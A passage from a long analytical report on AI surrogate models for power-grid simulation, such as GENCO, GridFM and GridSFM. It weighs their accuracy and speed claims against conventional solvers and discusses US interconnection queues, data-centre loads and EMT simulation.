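| GENCO | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 22 |
| CANOS-PF | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 72 |
| PowerFlowNet | 34 | 40 | 42 | 110 |
| GraphNeuralSolver | 35 | 38 | 39 | 77 |
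| Newton-Raphson | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

GENCO is clearly the best of the trained models, with an average error below 1% of the average power except near maximum load. But Puech and colleagues report that the worst mismatches of all four models often exceed several times the average power at a bus.

GENCO performs less well on larger grids. At 2,000 buses, its average mismatch in real power is about 1 MW, slightly better than the DC approximation's, but at 10,000 buses it is about 1.6 times the DC approximation's. The comparison is slightly unfair to GENCO, which also estimates the voltages and reactive power that the DC approximation leaves out.

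The results for contingencies are more encouraging. The team trained GENCO on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with up to two outages, then tested it with up to 20. With ten pieces of equipment out, 84% of its bus estimates had a mismatch below 1%, compared with 69% for the DC approximation. On lines loaded to between 100% and 110% of their rating, GENCO's average error was 0.4 percentage points. This is accurate enough to spot most overloads, though it could still miss a line at 100.2%.

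GENCO's accuracy on optimal power flow depends heavily on the test data. On an older benchmark where generator costs never change, the cost of its dispatch was within 0.3% of the conventional solver's on every grid. On the group's own data, with shuffled costs and altered lines, the gap at 2,000 buses was 1.5%. The DC version of optimal power flow had a larger cost gap, 2.8%, but a smaller mismatch in real power, 1.1 MW per bus compared with GENCO's 2.9 MW.

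The only test on a real grid's operating data used a year of half-hourly snapshots from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network. GENCO did poorly after training on artificial cases alone. After fine-tuning on 15,000 real snapshots, nearly the whole year, its average real-power mismatch fell to 3.4 MW, still slightly worse than the DC approximation's 2.9 MW. However, GENCO also predicts voltages, which the DC approximation does not.

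### What the speed claims compare

Dario Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told POWER magazine that GridFM can speed up power-flow calculations by a factor of 100. He gave the example of a Texas grid with 2,000 nodes, more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 contingencies and ten daily load patterns in five-minute steps. Analyzing every combination would take about 11.5 billion calculations, which Gil rounded to ten billion. In this example, conventional methods would take 20 years and GridFM two months, a 120-fold speedup. Stony Brook University reports that Hamann cited speedups of up to 1,000-fold for some analyses.

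The next table uses one scale to compare these claims with the project's goal of a billion scenarios a day and two conventional systems described earlier. The 1,000-fold row assumes Gil's conventional rate as the starting point.

| Claim or measurement | Grid | Cases per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gil's conventional method | Texas, 2,000 nodes | 16 |
| PJM's contingency analysis | PJM | 100 |
| Gil's estimate for GridFM | Texas, 2,000 nodes | 1,900 |
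| GENCO on one graphics processor | Test grid, 2,000 buses | At most about 2,500 |
| GridFM's goal of a billion a day | Not stated | 11,600 |
| Hamann's 1,000-fold gain | Not stated | 16,000 |
| PNNL's conventional software on 10,240 cores | Western grid | 33,000 |

The billion-a-day goal is about 730 times Gil's conventional rate, which fits reasonably well with Hamann's "up to 1,000". The target rate is also six times faster than Gil's estimate, and the Texas example would take ten days at that rate. But PNNL's conventional software has already run at almost three times the target rate on a whole interconnection. GridFM could offer a similar rate on much less hardware.

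Gil did not say which computer or solver the 20-year figure assumes. It works out to one calculation every 0.06 seconds, which would be consistent with a single processor core running the cases one at a time. If that is the baseline, 120 cores could also finish in two months without AI.

Puech and colleagues make a far more careful comparison. They test one NVIDIA H100, a high-end graphics processor (GPU), against all the cores of an 84-core conventional processor of the same generation, whereas earlier studies often compared a GPU with a single core. They also time the solvers on an ordinary case, since hard cases slow a conventional solver but not GENCO. The smallest version of GENCO was 28 times faster than Newton-Raphson on 2,000 buses and 29 times faster on 10,000. On grids of up to 500 buses it was at best about twice as fast, and they recommend the conventional solver for grids of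 that size.

Much of the 28-fold gain probably comes from a slow baseline. The gain jumps from 2 to 28 at the same point that the baseline changes. For the two largest grids, the team switched to a slower, more robust method within the same conventional software. The run times imply that this method needed about one core-second or more per case on 2,000 buses, while PNNL's software needed about 0.3 core-seconds for the much larger Western grid.

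In *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026), Donnot, Tazi and colleagues at RTE, the French transmission operator, timed seven conventional solvers on ordinary processors, two GPU solvers and three trained models. The speeds of the seven conventional solvers differed by a factor of several hundred to a thousand on identical inputs. The fastest trained model beat the best conventional solver running on one core but lost to it running on all 32 cores, which was on average 16 times faster than one core. The team's GPU solver, gpusim2grid, which runs Newton-Raphson on a whole batch of cases at once, also outran the trained models, and its answers satisfied the power-flow equations to within the usual tolerance.

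Donnot and colleagues have a stake in the result, since they wrote both of the winning solvers. They also did not time GENCO, and no one has yet compared it directly with a batched GPU solver. Even so, their result weakens the main argument for using AI on plain power flow. A GPU speeds up conventional methods too, so a utility that buys one could get fast, exact answers without AI.

Conventional solvers are an even stronger option for planners who can accept the DC approximation. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) describes a GPU program that solves DC cases about 100,000 times faster than two common packages. In its own tests, GENCO took about twice as long as an ordinary DC solver.

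The billion-a-day goal also doesn't specify a grid size. In the RTE tests, a widely used Python solver running on a 256-core server solved 15,200 cases a second on the 118-bus test grid, enough for a billion in about 18 hours. GENCO's run times imply that the goal would require at least five H100s for a 2,000-bus grid and at least 23 for a 10,000-bus grid. If speed keeps falling in proportion to size, a 70,000-bus model of the eastern United States would need 160 or more. A national laboratory has that many, so the project could reach its goal by adding chips, without improving the model.

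Optimal power flow is a better use for these models because it is much harder for conventional solvers. In one example from *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a standard solver took 24 seconds on a 2,000-bus Texas grid at normal load and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10%. GENCO was 81 times faster than the same solver on a grid of that size, again with all 84 cores in use. Donnot and colleagues accept that trained models bring real gains on this problem.

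### Grids the model has not seen

GridFM is meant for many utilities, so it has to work on networks outside its training data. The evidence that it can is weak. When Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on the 118-bus grid and tested it on others, its average mismatch per bus rose from 0.27 MVA to 49 MVA on a 57-bus grid and 870 MVA on a 500-bus grid. The other trained models did even worse, but an average mismatch of 870 MVA per bus still makes GENCO's results unusable on the 500-bus grid.

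Training on more grids helps somewhat. The team cut 100 smaller networks out of ten public test grids, generated 9,000 cases for each, and trained one model on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the model had an average mismatch of 11.1 MW on the 118-bus grid, compared with 2.3 MW for the DC approximation. Fine-tuning on 1,000 cases from that grid reduced the model's mismatch to 1.9 MW.

*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) is the most useful outside check on these models. The researchers, at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, tested GENCO, GridSFM and a third model, LUMINA, on altered, overloaded and unfamiliar grids. Without fine-tuning, GENCO did worse than the DC approximation on every grid tested, including one from its own training set.

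They then altered the 118-bus grid and tested a version of GENCO fine-tuned on the original. Removing lines raised the error by a factor of up to 5.5, while adding a single line raised it by a factor of up to 20, though it stayed below the DC error. They explain that every training case has the original network or a weaker one, so a strengthened network is outside the training data. Training on more than 10,000 cases from the original grid did not further reduce the error on the altered grid.

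GENCO was also inaccurate under heavy demand. Its training cases go up to about 1.25 times normal load. Beyond that, its estimated voltage fell much more slowly than the true voltage, so an engineer would see a healthy voltage on a grid close to collapse. At the grid's maximum load, the voltage error was 100 to 1,000 times larger than in the normal range.

These weaknesses directly affect GridFM's purpose, because planners study new lines and large new loads, while GENCO's training covers missing lines and familiar loads. The developers plan to include added equipment and growth in load and generation in the next version of gridfm-datakit. The gap in the training data looks fixable, since a conventional solver can produce these cases as easily as the present ones. It is harder to predict whether training on them will make the model reliable for every new line and load.

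### One general model or a small model for each grid

The early GridFM papers proposed a general model as "one foundation for all", which would spare each utility the work of designing and tuning its own. Improvements made for one task would carry over to the rest, and the model should also need fewer cases from a new grid. A small model's task is easier, however, because it covers only one network and its variations.

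GENCO's results on the 118-bus grid support both sides, depending on how much data a utility has.

| Cases from the 118-bus grid | General model, fine-tuned | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.93 MW | 3.81 MW |
| 10,000 | 0.27 MW | 0.92 MW |
| 250,000 | Slightly worse than scratch | Best |

A general model has the greatest advantage where training cases are scarce, but artificial power-flow cases take little computing to generate. At the rate reported for gridfm-datakit, an 84-core server would generate 250,000 cases for a 10,000-bus grid in about 21 hours. Saving a day of computing is a poor reason for a utility to choose a general model if it plans to use the model for years.

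Real operating data are harder to obtain. In the Hydro-Québec test, a model first trained on artificial cases from the utility's own network reached a mismatch of 3.4 MW with 15,000 real snapshots, while one trained from scratch reached only 21 MW. The benefit came from simulating the right grid. The earlier training didn't include other utilities' grids, so the result doesn't support the general approach.

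GridSFM is the strongest evidence for a general model. Bhan and colleagues at Microsoft Research, two universities and other institutions trained it for optimal power flow on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses. Under new conditions on those grids, the cost of its dispatch was off by 2.45% on average. The researchers then adapted it to unfamiliar grids of 6,470 and 10,000 buses, using only 100 solved cases for each and under 80 minutes on one GPU. The adapted model outperformed single-grid models trained on more data. Optimal power flow cases take more computation to solve than power-flow cases, so needing fewer of them saves more.

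Jolotia and Pareek's tests partly support this. Without fine-tuning, GridSFM was almost as accurate as usual on grids slightly outside its training range, but on a very different grid its dispatch error was ten times that of the DC version. LUMINA, trained on ten grids, was five times more accurate than the DC version on a grid it was trained on and 17 times less accurate on a new grid that was similar in size and other basic measures. GridSFM may have done better because it was trained on a wider range of grids, although the two models also differ in design.

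*Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether a single model will replace the specialised ones. In practice, the two approaches are already converging. In their speed tests, Puech and colleagues trained a separate copy of GENCO for each task and grid, so the copies share only their design and software. Similarly, a utility adopting GridFM today would start from a shared model and fine-tune it on its own network. Hamann describes a more ambitious approach, with models trained on millions of grids and operating conditions, but the 100 small networks used so far are too few to show whether this would remove the need for fine-tuning.

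## Interconnection studies and the steps AI can shorten

A new power plant in the United States usually takes about five years to go from applying for a grid connection to starting commercial operation. Some of that time goes into engineering studies, which involve many power-flow calculations. Hendrik Hamann, who leads GridFM, has claimed that AI cuts the simulations for a data centre from months or years to minutes. That is plausible for power flow, but conventional software can already run an ordinary set of cases in minutes. Faster simulation would save more time where engineers must repeat a study because other projects have dropped out.

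### From application to operation

PJM takes a generator's request through roughly six stages. Other operators' procedures are broadly similar.

1. *Application.* The developer sends a model of the plant, a deposit and proof that it controls the site. PJM checks them and asks for corrections.
2. *Cluster study.* PJM adds a whole batch of projects to its model of the grid and looks for problems such as overloaded lines. It then works out which upgrades would fix them and divides the cost among the projects that cause them.
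3. *Decision and restudy.* Each developer sees its likely costs and stays, changes its project or withdraws. PJM takes out the withdrawn projects and runs the study again.
4. *Facilities study.* The company that owns the nearby lines designs the connection and estimates its cost and construction time.
5. *Agreement.* The developer, the line owner and PJM sign a contract that sets out the work, the payments and the schedule.
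6. *Construction.* The developer builds the plant while the line owner builds the connection and any upgrades. After tests, the plant can start to supply power.

In practice the stages overlap. In March 2026 PJM was studying a batch of 270 projects called Transition Cycle 2, according to PJM's *Cycle Schedule Update* (2026). Its engineers were working with the owners of overloaded lines to plan reinforcements while the owners did the facilities studies. The last of three study phases began on 8 July, after developers had decided whether to continue. According to Lauver (2026), PJM would remove withdrawn projects from its models in that phase and then rerun the power-flow, short-circuit and stability studies. (A short-circuit study checks that circuit breakers can interrupt the current during a fault.) Selected projects in weak parts of the grid also needed EMT studies.

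One withdrawal can lead to others. Suppose three plants share a $60 million upgrade at $20 million each. If one withdraws, the other two may have to pay $30 million each. That may lead a second to withdraw, leaving the last plant to pay the full $60 million. But with fewer plants on the line, the grid may no longer need the upgrade. PJM has to run the cases again to find out.

*Queued Up* (Seel 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) explains that the rules behind this process date from 2003, when the grid had fewer and larger power plants. Operators usually studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival, so developers had reason to apply early even with a doubtful project. In July 2023 FERC approved Order 2023 to replace this approach with one the industry calls "first ready, first served". Its main elements are cluster studies, firmer deadlines, deposits, proof of readiness and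 penalties for withdrawing (S&P Global 2026).

### The size of the queue and the length of the wait

*Queued Up*, an annual report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, measures the interconnection queue, the projects waiting to connect to the grid. The July 2026 edition put the queue at 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year earlier and down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Solar accounted for 773 GW, storage for 749 GW, and gas for 253 GW, up 86% in a year for gas.

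Most of this capacity will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Developers withdraw more than 40% of capacity even after signing an interconnection agreement. The median project that signed in 2025 had waited well over three years for its agreement, and the median wait to begin operating was more than five years in the regions with data.

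The newest figures are better. The laboratory's data partner, Interconnection.fyi, put the queue at 1,919 GW at the end of June 2026. The table shows three other measures from its *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity withdrawn | 733 GW | 245 GW |
| Median time in the queue before withdrawal | 35 months | 21 months |
| Median time from application to operation | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |

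Interconnection.fyi credits Order 2023 for the earlier withdrawals, since studies now identify unworkable projects sooner. That is probably part of the explanation, but the record clean-out of 2025 also removed many old projects from the queue. Projects that withdraw from a younger queue will have waited less time, whatever the rules. The order can explain even less of the shorter wait for operation, because a plant that opened in early 2026 after a 4.8-year wait had applied in 2021, two years before FERC approved the order.

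California's interconnection queue fell by half in three years, from 363 GW to 182 GW, while the queues in Texas and in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, held steady or grew. Cycle 1, the first full batch under PJM's new process, had a deadline of 27 April 2026. It drew 811 projects totaling 220 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM's First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW*.

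### Data centres and other large loads

A data centre needs a similar study of the load it would add, but it applies under different rules. FERC regulates the connection of generators to the interstate transmission grid, while states regulate retail electricity sales. A data centre therefore normally applies to its local utility, and the procedure varies by utility and state. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that Virginia may adopt the cluster approach for loads as well.

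PJM expects demand in its region to grow by more than 30 GW between 2024 and 2030, largely because of data centres, according to Energy Central. That averages over 5 GW a year. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources* reports that PJM connected only about 2.1 GW of new generation in 2025, nearly all of it solar. Data centres could use a third of the electricity in US commercial buildings by 2050, according to a federal projection listed in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

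On 18 June 2026 FERC issued show-cause orders requiring the major grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. FERC had found that the rules appeared inadequate for data centres, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). David LaCerte of FERC, quoted in the same article, said FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail to act. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

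State authority remains an obstacle. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* by Howland (2026).

The operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November. PJM proposed to study large loads and generators together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and clearer costs. Howland (2026) describes the filings in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A joint study makes engineering sense. On the three-bus grid described earlier, the 15 MW data centre needed a stronger line, but a 15 MW generator beside it would remove the overload. An operator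 that studied the two separately could miss this and charge the data centre for an upgrade it doesn't need.

Customers can also avoid waiting for an upgrade by agreeing to cut their demand when the grid is short of capacity. Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that customers who are ready to do so will get power sooner.

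### What AI does at each step

AI has made the most progress with paperwork. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to help staff review applications. It picks out sections of documents that need a closer look, according to PJM (2026). Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, explains in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that HyperQ examines proof of site control and flags possible deficiencies, which frees staff for other work. A mistake at this stage is fairly easy to correct because the tool only marks a document for a person to check. A missed deficiency could cause more trouble if it were found after the cluster study had begun.

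PJM has not yet measured how much time HyperQ saves. In April it expected the tool to shorten studies, and in August it still planned to evaluate the effect throughout Cycle 1, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted* (2026). PJM closed applications on 27 April and announced the accepted projects 14 weeks later, on 3 August. It spent some of that time waiting for developers to correct their applications. PJM expects the whole process, up to a signed agreement, to take one to two years. Even if HyperQ had made the review instantaneous, it would have shortened that process by at most about three months.

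Duke Energy, which runs its own transmission system in the Carolinas, is another user. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that both Duke and PJM are successfully using AI in parts of the interconnection process. Order 2023 and extra staff are also shortening that process, so a before-and-after comparison of similar requests would be more useful than a general report of success.

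*Building the models* comes next. PJM required developers in Cycle 1 to supply a model for PSS/E, a standard program for power-flow and stability studies, but not one for EMT simulation, according to PJM's February *Cycle Schedule Update* (2026). Engineers must fit each model into the whole-grid model and make sure the combined version solves. A wrong voltage rating or a missing transformer can stop the solver or, worse, produce a believable wrong answer. The AI "copilots" that DOE wants from its Genesis projects could save more working time at this step than a faster solver would, but the projects have not yet demonstrated this.

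GridFM and similar models would fit into the step of *running the cases*. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning. The American Public Power Association reports that many grid operators are also adopting automation and AI software to speed up their studies. Automation doesn't have to involve a trained model. A script that removes the withdrawn projects, reruns the conventional solver and lists the new overloads would complete much of a restudy.

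*Finding upgrades* means searching through alternatives. An engineer can relieve an overload with a heavier wire, a second transformer, a device that pushes power onto another line, or a different connection point. Each option changes the flows elsewhere, so the engineer must rerun the contingencies. A surrogate could rank hundreds of options and leave the best few for a conventional solver. GENCO, GridFM's current model, is poorly suited to this because its training cases never add equipment.

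*Drafting reports* looks like an easier task for a language model, because much of a study report is tables of overloads, upgrades and costs with standard explanations. However, the model could miscopy a figure that a developer relies on when deciding whether to stay in the interconnection queue. Software can prevent this by inserting the numbers directly from the study results, so that the model writes only the explanations.

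Utilities are also using AI to look for spare capacity on the existing grid for data centres. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between National Grid and the company GridCARE that could shorten the time large loads wait to connect in New York, and an investment by Portland General Electric in AI-powered flexibility to speed up data-centre connections. Both entries describe what the tools are expected to achieve.

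### An earlier programme, AI4IX

DOE was already trying to speed up interconnection with AI before the Genesis Mission. On 25 November 2024 it offered up to $30 million through its AI for Interconnection (AI4IX) programme for partnerships between software developers, grid operators and energy developers to cut the time for reviewing and approving new generators. Applications for the first round were due on 10 January 2025, and DOE expected to choose the winners that winter, according to the Department of Energy's *AI for Interconnection (AI4IX)* (2024).

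DOE does not appear to have announced any winners of AI4IX funding. The programme depended on money from the 2021 infrastructure law, as Rani (2024) reported in *$30m to accelerate US energy interconnection process with AI4IX*. A year into the second Trump administration, DOE still had $25.8 billion from that law to award, more than a third of its total from the law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. AI4IX may be one of many programmes that have stalled.

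AI4IX is also missing from the 2025 activities and 2026 plans listed in the Department of Energy's *Interconnection Innovation e-Xchange (i2X)*, a presentation on DOE's main interconnection programme. This is weak evidence, because DOE set up AI4IX separately. The plans do include $4 million for experts to help transmission companies with modelling and studies, in packages worth up to $250,000 each. That is a much smaller sum, but help with modelling might be more useful than new software to a company that lacks engineers.

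If AI4IX has lapsed, DOE lost a chance to learn which administrative steps AI can shorten. The Genesis grid challenge also covers interconnection, but it focuses more on simulation and grid operation. HyperQ now does some of the work at PJM that AI4IX was supposed to encourage elsewhere.

### From months to minutes

Hamann said at the Genesis Mission summit in July 2026 that simulation studies for connecting a data centre take months and sometimes years without AI. With AI, "we can do it literally in minutes", Stony Brook University quotes him as saying. His claim covers only simulation, not permits or construction. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the speed of ordinary software.

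Suppose an engineer tests a data centre under ten grid conditions, such as a summer afternoon and a winter morning, with 9,000 contingencies each, for a total of 90,000 power-flow cases. PJM's control-room software, which solves 6,000 cases a minute, would take 15 minutes. GENCO would take about 36 seconds at its best speed for a 2,000-bus grid, and longer on a model as large as PJM's. Solving the cases would therefore account for very little of the time if a study of this size takes months.

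Speed matters for larger studies. Testing every pair of contingencies under the same ten conditions means running about 400 million cases, which would take PJM's system 46 days and GENCO about 44 hours. PNNL's conventional software could finish in under four hours on its 10,240 cores. Hamann's comparison is therefore fair for a planner with ordinary equipment who wants to check far more cases than usual, but much less fair for one with a large computer or a modest list of cases.

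The power-flow cases are also only one part of the simulation. PJM's restudy includes short-circuit and stability calculations, and some projects need EMT studies, none of which GENCO does. An engineer would also have to rerun borderline cases with a conventional solver, but if GENCO flagged 5% of the 90,000 cases, PJM's software could recheck them in 45 seconds. Dangerous cases that GENCO fails to flag are a harder problem, and it is least accurate under heavy demand, which a large data centre creates.

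Even a perfect simulator would leave the rest of the study untouched. If a study takes $T$ months, of which $S$ are simulation, a simulator that is $k$ times faster reduces the total to

$$T_{\text{new}} = (T - S) + \frac{S}{k}$$

In an illustrative 12-month study, simulation takes three months. Collecting data, correcting models, choosing upgrades, consulting line owners and writing reports take the other nine.

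| Simulation speed-up | Time spent on simulation | Whole study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 9 days | 9.3 months |
| 100-fold | 1 day | 9.03 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2 hours | 9.003 months |

If the simulation ran 100 times faster, the total would still be about nine months. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up, and going from 100-fold to 1,000-fold saves less than a day. Halving the nine months spent on other steps would save more time than any of these speed-ups, cutting the total to 7.5 months with no change to the simulation.

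The result depends on how much of the study is assumed to be simulation. If simulation took nine of the 12 months, a 100-fold speed-up would cut the study to about three. Operators could settle this by publishing how many days each step takes, separating computing time from the time engineers spend preparing cases. Without such figures, it is also hard to judge DOE's February target of making interconnection decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. Even a 20-fold gain would require finishing the 12-month study in 18 days, which no simulator can achieve alone.

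### Delays outside the study

Critics of the focus on faster studies can point to delays after the studies end. About 46 GW of projects in PJM already had signed agreements, according to Energy-Storage.news, yet PJM connected 2.1 GW in 2025. At that pace, the signed projects would take about 22 years to connect. Their developers have study results but may still lack permits, equipment, a loan or a buyer for their power, or may be waiting for a line owner to finish an upgrade.

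Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026), which two consultancies produced for the business association, records progress in most regions. But Caitlin Marquis, a managing director at the association, describes the delays after an interconnection agreement as "both persistent and opaque". The consultants recommend automating studies, but also want operators to report more on the construction phase, where outsiders can't easily see who is holding up a project.

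PJM's fast track takes up to ten large projects a year that can start operating within three years, and PJM expects about ten months from submission to agreement, according to Energy Central. The track opened on 31 July 2026. In October PJM approved two batteries and an expansion of a gas plant, which it expects to be online by mid-2029, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*. On that schedule, a project that applied on opening day would spend about ten months on review and agreement, then roughly two years on other work. Making the studies instant would save well under a third of the total time.

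Nationally, though, construction does not appear to cause most of the delay. The median project takes well over three years to reach an agreement and somewhat more than five to reach operation. The two medians come from different groups of projects, but they suggest that more than half of the wait comes before the agreement. Projects spend much of that time in line or lose it when a study has to start again. The fast track cuts the wait for an agreement to ten months by admitting a few well-prepared projects, without using a new kind of solver.

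Restudies are the best argument for faster simulation. Suppose two rounds of withdrawals follow the 12-month study in the example. The engineers already have the data and models, so each restudy takes only three months, two of them spent on simulation. The whole process then lasts 18 months, including seven months of simulation. A 100-fold speed-up in simulation would cut the total to about 11 months, a saving of 38%, compared with 25% without the restudies. An operator could also simulate the likely withdrawals in advance and show each developer what it would pay if neighbouring projects withdrew. Fewer developers would then be surprised by a larger bill, which might prevent some later withdrawals.

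Faster simulation also lets planners compare more ways of connecting a project. A utility that offers a data centre an early connection in return for flexibility has to estimate how many hours a year it would cut the supply. A year of hourly contingency checks, the 78.8 million cases counted earlier, takes about nine days at PJM's pace. GENCO could do it in about nine hours on a 2,000-bus grid, so an engineer could try a new site, a larger battery or a different limit every day instead of every week or two. An option that avoids an upgrade could save years of construction.

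Some developers submit a request largely to find out what a connection would cost, and withdraw when they see the answer. A rough estimate from a surrogate model would let them rule out bad sites without entering the queue. The estimate need not be exact, as long as the formal study follows. Easier screening could also attract more applications for the few good sites, and PJM would then still need deposits and proof of readiness to keep the queue short.

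## Simulating fast disturbances from data centres and inverters

GENCO and other power-flow models describe a grid that has settled after a disturbance. Before the grid settles, solar plants, batteries and data centres may disconnect within a fraction of a second, and engineers need electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation to study some of these cases. PNNL has a Phase I award to speed up EMT simulation with AI. In published tests, learned models of grid dynamics have run hundreds of times faster than conventional software, but those tests covered slower behaviour than EMT simulation does. Learned models have also closely matched EMT results, but only for a single inverter.

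### A fault that disconnected 3,800 MW

On 22 July 2026, the day DOE announced its first Genesis projects, a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. Protective equipment correctly took the line out of service, but data centres in the area still switched to their backup supplies, which removed 2,970 MW of load. The sudden loss raised the voltage, causing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures. That was nearly 4% of its load at the time and the largest such loss in its history. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

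NERC had already investigated a smaller event on 10 July 2024, when a failed lightning arrester caused six faults in 82 seconds on one line because automatic equipment kept reconnecting the line. Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, recounts the findings in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected, most of it at the third dip. Some data centres follow what NERC (2025) calls the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. After three voltage dips within a minute, they stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand.

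According to PJM, wind and solar plants used to cause similar trouble because their inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

### What phasors leave out

The voltage on the grid is a wave that repeats every 16.7 milliseconds. Most stability studies don't calculate the wave point by point. They write it as

$$v(t) = V(t)\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 60\,t + \theta(t)\right)$$

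and follow only its size $V$ and angle $\theta$, which together make up a phasor. This works well when both change slowly compared with the wave itself. Large generators meet that condition, since their heavy rotors take around a second to swing back and forth. The studies usually also assume that the three phases, the three waves that a transmission line carries, stay balanced.

An inverter has no rotor, so its software measures the voltage wave, estimates the angle and adjusts the current thousands of times a second. During a fault, the wave can jump or change shape, and the software may then misjudge the angle and make the inverter inject the wrong current or shut down. Nearby inverters can also react to one another and start a fast oscillation. In a data centre, an electronic switch can move the load to batteries in a fraction of a cycle. A phasor model does not include the voltage wave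 that these controls measure. According to *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026), EMT simulation can be necessary for faults where the shape of the wave matters and for fast interactions between converter controls.

A phasor study could still have captured much of the 2024 event. Each dip lasted at least 40 milliseconds, or ten typical time steps in such a study, and the counters tallied dips over a whole minute. A planner who knew about the counters could have added the three-dip rule to an ordinary stability model. Without that rule, even a detailed EMT simulation would have missed the disconnection.

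### The cost of following the wave

EMT simulation calculates the wave itself, so it needs many steps within each cycle. The table gives the number of steps for ten seconds of grid time. The shortest step comes from British guidance, cited by Li and colleagues, that models should work with steps of 10 to 20 microseconds.

| Length of step | Steps per cycle | Steps in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds (phasor) | 4 | 2,500 |
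| 50 microseconds (EMT) | 333 | 200,000 |
| 10 microseconds (EMT) | 1,667 | 1,000,000 |

Shortening the time step from 4 milliseconds to 50 microseconds multiplies the number of steps by 80. Each step also requires more computation, because the program calculates the three phases separately and includes the inner controls of every inverter.

*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulating one second of a 240-bus simplification of the Western grid takes about half a minute of computing, even with software that runs in parallel. At that rate, a ten-second run takes five minutes, and one run for a fault on each of the model's 329 lines takes 27 hours. Estimating the chance of a one-in-a-thousand event to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs, or nearly a year.

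Better conventional methods can lower these figures. *A Nested Heterogeneous Multiscale Framework for Power System Dynamic Simulation* (2026) describes a solver that takes tiny time steps within short windows and long jumps between them. The solver simulated 50 seconds on a 390-bus test grid in 24.5 seconds, 11 times faster than full EMT simulation. Even the full simulation needed about 5.4 seconds of computing per simulated second, far less than Almada and colleagues report for a smaller network. The two grids and programs differ too much for a direct comparison, but the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for power flow.

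### SwiftFlow-EMT

PNNL's Phase I project, SwiftFlow-EMT, combines a foundation model for EMT behaviour with an AI assistant for planners. PNNL will train the model on detailed EMT simulations of many operating conditions, contingencies and network layouts. Measurements from a hardware testbed will supplement the simulations and help validate the model.

The design joins two kinds of neural network. A graph neural network passes information between connected buses, as in GENCO. A neural differential equation estimates how fast each quantity is changing, and an ordinary numerical solver adds up the changes over time. PNNL has not published its equations, but a simple version of the combination is

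$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}_i}{dt} = f\Big(\mathbf{x}_i,\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} m(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j),\ \mathbf{u}_i(t)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the voltages, currents and control states at bus $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of buses connected to it, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ describes the disturbance. Training sets the functions $f$ and $m$. *Graph Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Power System Identification* (2026) applies the same family of methods to a nine-bus system, including versions with parts of the network added or removed. It uses frequency and voltage measurements instead of full waveforms, which makes its task easier than SwiftFlow-EMT's.

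On a small network, the model would replace the whole EMT simulation. On a large one, it would cover only the area of interest, such as the lines around a new data centre, while a phasor simulation covered the rest. In this hybrid, the two parts exchange voltages and currents at the boundary, and the model would have to simulate 80 EMT steps of 50 microseconds for each 4-millisecond phasor step. A fast oscillation between two inverters will not appear if one of them is on the phasor side, so the engineer has to choose the boundary carefully.

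The assistant would generate and check the data, run the simulations and help interpret the results. PNNL intends the model to screen scenarios and flag the ones that engineers need to simulate in full. If each full simulation takes five minutes, running 10,000 scenarios one after another would take about 35 days. If the model flagged 5% of them, simulating only those would take about 42 hours. As with GENCO, the main risk is that the model fails to flag a dangerous case.

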